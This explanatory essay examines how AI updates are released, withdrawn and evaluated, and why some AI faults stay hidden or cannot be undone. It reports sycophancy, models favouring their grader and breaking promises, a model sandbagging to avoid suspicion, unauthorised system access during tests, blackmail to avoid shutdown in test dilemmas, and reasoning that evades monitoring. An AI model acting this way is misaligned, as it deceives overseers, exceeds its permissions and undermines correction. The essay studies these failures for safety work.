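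2. OpenAI found a likely cause. Within days, it concluded that it had given too much weight to answers that users liked. It called this an early assessment, since it had made several changes at once and any of them might have contributed.
3. Nobody can say whether the harm stayed limited. The faulty version was in use for about five days, but all of ChatGPT's users could have met it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but they do not link those cases to this update.
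4. The correction was fast, but it came after the update had reached everyone.
5. The trials hardly differed. Hundreds of millions of people received the same model, so they amounted to one trial of OpenAI's release process. Other companies' models offered limited variety, since experts considered sycophancy a problem across the industry, according to Fortune (2025).
6. The lesson carried over in part. OpenAI added sycophancy tests and promised to let bad behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its next default model, GPT-5, flattered users less, and a team including Stanford psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems. But a year after the update, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic that showed sycophancy in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

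OpenAI might have learned some of this before releasing the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that OpenAI was already working on its own test when it released the update. But OpenAI did publish an unusually detailed explanation, from which other developers could learn without repeating the mistake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared the explanation to a good report on an outage.

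The rollback removed only part of the fault. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. That version was also better at mathematics, science and programming than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. A rollback reverses only the changes made since the restored version, so a fault that builds up over several updates can survive it. Going back further removes more of the fault but also more of the improvements.

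### People, harm and time

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much harm a faulty update does:

harm ≈ people exposed × harm rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to withdraw)

The harm rate is the number of people harmed per user per day. OpenAI changed the system prompt to try to lower the harm rate while it prepared the rollback, which then reduced the number of people exposed.

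Suppose an update makes a model so agreeable when it gives medical advice that each day one user in a million stops taking a medicine they need. The developer takes two days to decide on a rollback and complete it. Releasing the update to 500 million people at once would harm 500 people a day, while releasing it to a random 1% of them would harm five a day. The total number of people harmed in each case depends on how the developer notices the fault.

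| When the developer notices | People harmed, full release | People harmed, 1% release |
|---|---|---|
| After two days in both cases | 2,000 | 20 |
| After two days with the full release and ten with the 1% release | 2,000 | 60 |
| After 1,000 people have come to harm | 2,000 | 1,010 |

The smaller release prevents 99% of the harm in the first example but only about half in the last, because the developer has to wait 200 days for 1,000 cases. Few developers would wait that long. Most would probably release the update to everyone after two weeks, when 70 cases had gone unnoticed.

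A small release therefore protects people well only if the developer can recognise a fault from few cases. This is easy when users complain. If one user in 10,000 objects to the flattery each day, even the 1% release produces 500 complaints a day. But the developer has to look deliberately for rare or subtle harms. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release, but the company did not use it to look for sycophancy, so the test did nothing to reduce the harm from the full release.

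The formula is crude because it assumes that everyone uses the model every day and that harm grows steadily with time. A chatbot that flatters one person for a month may do more harm than one that flatters 30 people for a day each. The formula also leaves out any harm that continues after the developer withdraws the update.

### Undoing an update does not undo its effects

The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update much faster than OpenAI did, yet its customers needed days to recover. Its Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack and regularly receives small files that describe new kinds of suspicious activity. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike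 outage* (2024) that the file had by then affected about 8.5 million Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The new file required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it went past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The software that checked new files missed the problem because it was also written for 21 pieces of information. CrowdStrike had already sent out four files of the same type without trouble, but this was no evidence that the 21st place worked, because those files accepted any value there and Falcon had never needed to read it.

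CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these precautions did not cover the small files, so customers running an older version of Falcon could still receive the faulty file along with everyone else. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages and to let customers control when they arrive.

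The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services, including airlines. Limiting an update to a small share of machines therefore does not guarantee little harm, because the harm also depends on which machines receive it. If a hospital receives a faulty update on every computer, it is no better off because most other hospitals have not received it.

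Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. CrowdStrike acknowledged in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* that some of the others crashed again before they could download the correction. GeekWire reported that somebody had to repair each of these machines by starting it in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and deleting the file. About 99% of the machines running Falcon on Windows were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

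OpenAI had an easier technical task. ChatGPT runs on servers that the company controls, so it could restore the earlier model without asking users to repair anything. But it could not undo what people had already done with the faulty model's answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could also prolong some of the effect if the restored model drew on exchanges in which the faulty one had praised a bad plan.

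The damage was also harder to find. CrowdStrike could estimate how many machines remained broken by counting those that had stopped connecting, but OpenAI had no such count of people who had acted on bad advice.

### The missing comparison group

To measure what an update did to people, researchers need to know how those people would have fared without it. In the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. Some of them would have had the same symptoms without ever using a chatbot, so researchers cannot tell from the figure whether ChatGPT made such symptoms more common, less common or neither.

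Suppose a developer updates a chatbot in September, and the share of students who say they are lonely rises from 20% to 24% by November. The update may have caused the rise, or students may be lonelier because they moved away for a new term. If a random half of the students had kept the old version and loneliness among them had risen from 20% to 23%, the update would probably account for only one of the four percentage points. When all the students get the update on the same day, nobody can make this comparison.

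Other comparisons are weaker. People who use a rival's chatbot may differ in age, work or health from those who use this one, and the rival's model may have similar faults. Researchers could also check whether loneliness falls after a rollback, but everyone switches back at about the same time, which again leaves no comparison group, and friendships that ended during the update may not resume after it is withdrawn.

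Comparing heavy and light users has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were already struggling may also have used ChatGPT more.

An A/B test provides a comparison group while it runs. OpenAI's test compared ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which reveal little about a person's health or friendships. Even a longer test with better measures would miss some effects that pass from one user to another.

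For example, suppose an updated chatbot flatters users by telling them they are right in arguments, so each user starts one extra quarrel a month with a friend. In a test on 1% of users, almost all of those friends still have the old version, so the test users have about one extra quarrel each and the comparison group has almost none. After a full release, each person is also drawn into a quarrel that a friend starts, which makes two. The A/B test correctly measures the effect on its participants but predicts only half the effect of a full release.

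A small test can also overstate a benefit. If a chatbot writes better job applications than its competitors, the few people who have it in a test may get more interviews. Once every applicant has it, they may get no more interviews than before.

A developer can detect more of these effects by giving the new version to some whole towns or schools and leaving others on the old one, so that most friends and classmates have the same version. The number of groups then limits how much the developer can learn, as in medical trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment.

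### When users depend on the model

In April 2025, users wanted OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update. It was only a few days old, so few people could have come to rely on it. When OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether in August, the model had been in ChatGPT for more than a year.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Many users objected. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and that all paying users could select it again by 12 August. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as calling the sudden removal of models that people depended on in their work "a mistake".

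Some users objected to GPT-4o's removal because they had built creative projects around it and needed time to adapt, which OpenAI later gave as one reason for restoring it. Others were attached to the model itself. One, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. But shortly before the removal, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

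GPT-4o's warmth made it risky for some people and made others want to keep it. A fault of this kind can be hard to correct, because the people most exposed to it may be the most opposed to losing the model. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that withdrawing a chatbot without warning could also harm people who rely on it for advice about their lives.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the first attempt and with 15 days' notice. By then the company had given newer models more warmth and more choice of personality, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That share can still be a large number of people. Fortune (2026) reported that during a podcast with Altman that month, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Even this withdrawal was partial, because other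 companies could still use the model through OpenAI's API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

Dependence therefore lengthens the time a developer takes to decide. Withdrawing a model brings immediate complaints and cancelled subscriptions, while the harm from keeping it may be uncertain and falls mostly on users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under such pressure is likely to want stronger evidence before it removes a model people like. Dependence makes faults that take months to notice the hardest to correct, because more people will have come to rely on the model by then.

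Businesses also need time to replace a model. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI did this because it did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, not because the models were faulty. It proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract provided, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. That gave programmers 76 days to make other arrangements. If 500 million people kept using the faulty medical model in the earlier example for that long, another 38,000 of them would come to harm.

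## Failures that stay hidden and fixes that do not carry over

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days because users could see the flattery. Users do not complain about faults they cannot see, so a developer that relies on complaints will leave those faults in place. If it trains a model until the complaints stop, it may hide a fault without fixing it.

### Rewarding a quiet dashboard

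In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this process is enough to align AI, humanity will probably survive, because companies already work this way. He concludes that researchers should concentrate on the cases where it is not enough.

In one of his examples, a software executive who worries about bugs pays programmers a bonus for any change that reduces the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for any change that increases it. The programmers stop making the software report its errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, since nobody sees the new problems. This can happen without any programmer intending it, because the bonus rewards changes that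 only silence error messages as well as changes that fix bugs.

Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, has the same effect. It corrects faults that the raters recognise, but if they regularly overlook a certain kind of fault, answers containing it can score better than sound answers that look less impressive, and training will favour the fault. This can happen even if the model is not clever.

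People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks a future model for a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The generator works, and the inventor publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Tests of how well it generates power would not answer that question, no matter how many were run.

Leaded petrol is his historical example. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and a test on an engine would have confirmed it. It also made people less intelligent and more aggressive, but only after long exposure. Detecting that would have required a test lasting decades on a large population, which is roughly what happened when the world adopted the fuel. Drivers could tell how well their engines ran each time they used it, but they learned almost nothing about its effect on children.

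A commenter objected that the inventors of leaded petrol knew it was harmful and sold it for profit. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so the danger was only partly hidden. But the harm was slow and diffuse, which made it hard to show how much damage the fuel was doing, and those who profited from it had little reason to find out.

### The reply that iteration works by degrees

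Another commenter objected that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. It may make models safer without making them safe enough, and how much it can improve safety is an open question.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers a day, of which raters would recognise 80. Training eliminates 62 of those 80 and makes another ten too hard for raters to spot. The model now gives 38 wrong answers a day, but raters would recognise only eight of them, or 21%, compared with 80% at the start. The commenter could point to the fall from 100 to 38, and Wentworth to the 30 errors that raters would miss. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 30 can do.

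Wentworth replied that ordinary business would bring much of the improvement anyway, as customers complain, engineers fix bugs and companies hire testers. Extra research on RLHF would then matter only if alignment were too hard for ordinary business but easy enough for improved RLHF, and he considered that range of difficulty very narrow. The commenter thought it could be wide, because RLHF might work only after a lot of research, or early failures might lead researchers to better methods.

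Wentworth also put the probability that iteration will fail to align AGI at "close to 1". His examples show how iteration can fail, but they give little support for a probability that high.

A third commenter argued that society already has a defence against hidden problems, because an organisation that hides too many of them loses its customers or funding and collapses, usually before it can do much harm to outsiders. Its staff then join healthier organisations. Like Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, this defence fails if rival companies all rely on one model, because customers who leave one company will find the same hidden fault at the next.

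### Models that follow the grader

Much of today's training rewards a model based on scores from a program called a grader. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model behave the same way.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model follows its grader more than its users. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If each copy then writes in the style its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader more than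 the users. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

The test used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more often, whether the documents described a conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, the results changed much less from version to version.

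Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the opposite. The models broke the promise in the following shares of runs.

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
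|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked safer than the other when both had learned that honesty was rewarded, but it broke far more promises when it had learned the opposite. A developer who compared the two only in the first case would have missed this. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

Customers did not use these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. All four versions came from a single training run, so the study is only one trial of the training method. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the later versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the change.

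The experiment shows that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it has learned about its grader, which is not the same as hiding a fault. The researchers also cite a case that comes closer to hiding one, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, and it deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

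### Faults that nobody reads about

Developers can catch some of this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that may become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. In Claude Opus 4.8, such a method revealed signs that the model was attending to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

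A failure can go unnoticed even when the developer has a complete record of it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered only in August while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers.

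Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but models tend to be lenient towards answers like their own, so Claude may have missed some cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in reports on earlier models but had not removed them.

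### Repairing the test and missing the fault

Anthropic has studied why some fixes carry over to new situations better than others. In 2025, its researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas to see whether they would behave badly. In one, an AI agent could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer about an affair, and Claude 4 models sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That training had worked well enough for chatbots, but its effects did not carry over when the models began to work as agents.

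The obvious fix was to train the model on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated thousands of them and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the responses in which the model behaved well. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and finally ordinary conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma. They measured how often each resulting model misbehaved in three test dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

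| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have the same result, but the models differed in Anthropic's automated audit, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained to give advice did best overall.

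The company's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without those imitations. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Kutasov and colleagues call such narrow repairs risky because they "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while leaving most of it in place.

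The quality of the explanations mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

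Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation. They trained models first on documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Examples alone may fit several lessons, so a developer who sees a model imitate them correctly cannot tell which lesson it learned.

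Kutasov and colleagues' work is also an example of successful trial and error. Anthropic noticed a failure, tested several explanations and found a remedy that worked outside the original cases, much as Wentworth's critic had expected. But the researchers could recognise the better remedy only because they had kept some tests separate from the training. They warn that their tests cannot cover every situation, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models.

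The problem has not gone away. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He does not say how often, but his account is compatible with the experiments, which show only that some lessons carry over.

### A year without a disaster

Like tests, a long record of safe use can mislead, because how much it proves depends on what the model could have done. Suppose people think a model is equally likely to be well aligned or dangerously misaligned, and that a well-aligned model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year. If a misaligned model would be capable enough to have a 60% chance, a year without a disaster raises the probability that the model is well aligned from 50% to 71%. If a misaligned model would be too weak to do much and have only a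 2% chance, a year without a disaster raises that probability to only 50.3%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because experience with earlier models made severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The company acknowledged that it could be wrong, for example if the models recognised tests more often than it thought, or if their abilities and tendencies changed suddenly as they grew.

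METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

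The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an informed judgement, not a new measurement. It also does not show that the models were misaligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

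If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, that protection will weaken as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research, though it again judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A developer may therefore not know when a record of safe use is no longer good evidence that the next model will be safe.

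### Hidden faults in shared models

When many products share a model, they all have its hidden faults before anyone starts to look for them. Suppose 100 clinics plan to use a model to advise patients with a chronic illness, and a flaw in its advice damages patients' kidneys after five years. If ten clinics adopt the model each year, the first ten will see the damage after five years. The 40 that started later can still stop in time, and the other 50 will never have used it. If all 100 adopt the model in the same month, the damage appears in all of them at once, and no clinics are left to compare them with.

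If the flaw had caused a rash within a week, spreading adoption over ten years would have helped much less, because the clinics could have protected most patients with a trial of a few weeks. The longer a fault takes to appear, the more people a rapid release exposes before the first warning. Even a clear warning is too late if it comes after a failure that nobody can reverse.

A narrow fix to a shared model can also remove the warning sign everywhere at once. Suppose 500 companies use the same bookkeeping assistant, which skips a required check in ten of every 1,000 reports. In nine of those, it doesn't mention the omission. In the tenth, it writes that it ran the check, and customers notice because the software's log shows that it didn't. The developer trains the model to stop making this false claim. The assistant still skips the check in ten of every 1,000 reports, but complaints stop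 at all 500 companies on the day of the update.

If the companies instead used models from five developers, and all five models had the same fault, four of them would still make the false claim after one developer's repair. Someone investigating the complaints might then discover the skipped checks. This advantage disappears if every developer makes the same narrow repair, which is more likely when they all train their models to pass the same public tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks. A test that a developer keeps out of training can still reveal a fault, but only until the developer starts training on it.

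A shared model makes it easier to search for a fault that people know how to recognise. Anthropic could scan 481 million transcripts because it held them all. But it first scanned for specific signs, such as web addresses that would suggest an internet connection. The skipped checks would be harder to find this way, because a report that leaves out a check may contain nothing unusual to search for.

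## Failures that cannot be undone

A clinic can stop using a model that damages patients' kidneys, even if the warning comes too late for some of them. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, and CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers. Such failures may do lasting harm, but people can still find the cause and do better next time. After an irrecoverable failure, society can no longer correct the mistake.

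### No second attempt

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable. A worldwide recession is global but endurable, because humanity recovers. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

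Bostrom argues that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even wars by trial and error, because they went through many of them. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster this way. Society would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything went wrong.

Bostrom's first example of such a risk from human activity is the first atomic explosion. Beforehand, some people worried that it might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb to find out would have risked causing that reaction, so physicists had to rely on calculation. The reaction turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the explosion as a risk because people can only base decisions on what they know at the time.

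Wildavsky trusted prevention mainly against dangers that people understood well, while Bostrom calls for preventing harms that nobody has ever seen. The two views are compatible, because prevention may be the only strategy available against such harms and still work poorly.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar argument to alignment in a June 2022 list of its difficulties. He argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn a lot from weaker systems, but they cannot learn from a failure that kills them.

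Yudkowsky does not consider AI alignment impossible. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He also does not ask for perfection, and would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

He questions how well earlier lessons carry over. Developers have to train systems while they are too weak to be dangerous, then rely on that training in systems with options the weak ones never had. A weak system has no real chance of overpowering its operators, so nobody can observe what it would do if it had one. Researchers can try to create such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee the right problems, reproduce them accurately and find remedies that still work when the problems arise in stronger systems.

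Spacecraft engineers face a milder version of this. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that the United States launched in 1992. Controllers lost contact after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours during the flight, and they exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test valves on Earth, but they could not repair this one in flight. The probe was lost, but other engineers could learn from the failure and build another, whereas a failure on Yudkowsky's critical try would leave nobody to do so.

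The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the separate claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often blurs the two. He argues that researchers can build small-scale examples of alignment failures and work towards standards they do not yet meet for understanding models. They can also study in advance whether AI systems would fake good behaviour. Solving that problem would let them go on to study later ones, which hardly matter if this one goes unsolved.

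Christiano also expects developers to keep training their systems as they gradually become more intelligent. He sees no reason to expect a drastic leap from weak to strong systems.

Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems provide information, so the disagreement is about how much of it will still apply to more powerful ones. Suppose a powerful system is safe only if ten separate remedies all work the first time, and each works or fails independently. If each has a 50% chance, all ten will work about one time in a thousand. If experiments raise each chance to 90%, all ten will work 35% of the time, and at 99% they will do so 90% of the time. So researchers can learn a great deal from experiments and still face poor odds. Correlation would improve the odds. If the remedies always worked or failed together, a 90% chance for each would mean a 90% chance for all ten.

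Anthropic's experiments on blackmail give some support to Christiano's view, since training a model to advise people improved its behaviour in situations unlike those in its training. But the experiments could not test the step that worries Yudkowsky, because the models were not powerful enough.

Christiano is more worried about institutions than about the science. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so perhaps nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. Even a smaller disaster might not. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might conclude that misuse was the real danger all along, and that they need to build a stronger AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

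People disagree widely about how likely an irrecoverable failure is. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he expects the basic disputes to remain open until it is too late to change course. The psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of such scenarios since at least 2018. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, whose estimates range from one in five to one in three.

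Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about the remedy. In an August 2026 debate, written up in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky suggested that aligning superintelligence is beyond today's human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed. These figures are all personal judgements, with no record of similar cases to check them against.

### Twenty regions and twenty releases

A failure that the world could have survived can become one that it cannot if it happens everywhere at once. Suppose 20 regions are considering the same AI design to run their power, water and hospitals, and there is a 2% chance that the design has a flaw that would ruin every region that adopts it. If all 20 adopt it on the same day, they have a 2% chance of losing everything, an average loss of 0.4 regions. If they adopt it one at a time and stop at the first failure, they lose at most one region,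 and the average loss is 0.02 regions.

The second figure holds only if the flaw shows at once and stays local. If one region adopts the design each year and the flaw takes five years to appear, five regions will have adopted the design by then, and the average loss is 0.1. If the first failure spreads to every region through shared networks, the average loss is 0.4 again, so adopting the design one region at a time doesn't reduce it.

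When the flaw does show at once, the other 19 regions don't have to adopt the design one at a time. They can wait for the first region's result and, if it reveals no flaw, all adopt the design together. If that trial takes a year, they give up about 19 region-years of benefits in total and prevent the loss of 0.38 regions on average. The wait is worthwhile if losing a region is worse than going without the design there for about 50 years, as it surely would be.

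The regions could instead use 20 different designs, each with an independent 2% chance of a fatal flaw. If all of them adopted at once, the average loss would still be 0.4 regions. The chance of losing at least one region would rise from 2% to 33%, but the chance of losing all 20 would fall to almost zero, so the surviving regions could learn from the failures and help the victims.

A worldwide release reaches every region. Suppose developers make 20 such releases, each with an independent 2% chance of irrecoverable failure. The chance of avoiding such a failure in all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For that chance to be at least 99%, the risk per release would have to be no more than about 0.05%.

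People would also learn little about the risk from surviving these releases. If they initially thought risks of 2% and 0.1% per release were equally likely, 20 safe releases would raise the probability of the lower figure only to 59%.

This result assumes that each release carries a separate risk. If there were instead a 2% chance that all the releases shared one flaw, which would show in the first, then surviving the first would mean surviving them all, and the probability of that would be 0.98. A developer whose releases differ only slightly may be closer to 0.98, while one that keeps adding new abilities is closer to 0.67.

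### Taking smaller steps

Nobody can test a method on a dangerously capable system without running such a system. Every technical plan for aligning one therefore depends on a substitute, such as experiments with weaker models, mathematical theories of how agents behave or tools for inspecting a model's internal activity. Even good theories can fail in new conditions. Newton's law of gravity described most planets' orbits very well but was slightly wrong about Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun. Astronomers could keep observing Mercury until Einstein explained the difference, but AI developers may not be able to keep studying a dangerous system until they understand why their theory failed.

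Some alignment researchers accept that this gap will never close completely and argue for taking smaller steps across it. Developers can look for methods more likely to work in unfamiliar conditions, or keep the next system closer to what they already know. A model that surpasses people in one skill, in a setting where failure would do little harm, is a smaller step than one that surpasses them in every skill and has free access to the internet.

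*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests one way to divide the problem. People would first create an AI they could trust to replace human researchers, and this successor would then solve the remaining alignment problems. Humans would have to get only the first step right themselves, but any mistake they failed to notice in the successor could affect every later step.

Smaller steps also mean more steps. Suppose one big leap has a 20% chance of irrecoverable failure. Ten steps with a 2% chance each would have a combined chance of 18%, which is hardly better. If each step's risk were 0.5%, the total would fall to about 5%. Dividing a leap therefore helps much only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises. That could happen if most failures along the way were survivable and developers took the time to study them. Proposed waiting periods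 between releases are meant to allow this. A company racing its competitors would find it hard to take that time, so smaller steps probably require less competition as well as better techniques.

### Two models of how fast to adopt

Economists have studied the related problem of how quickly society should adopt a technology when it does not yet know the dangers. Two models lead to almost opposite recommendations.

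Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There may or may not be a disaster ahead, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If it strikes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back. People learn about the danger only by waiting. If p₀ is the initial probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then the probability after t years without one is

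p = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

In their numerical example, p₀ is 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The probability that a disaster is still to come falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one and to 3.3% after 40.

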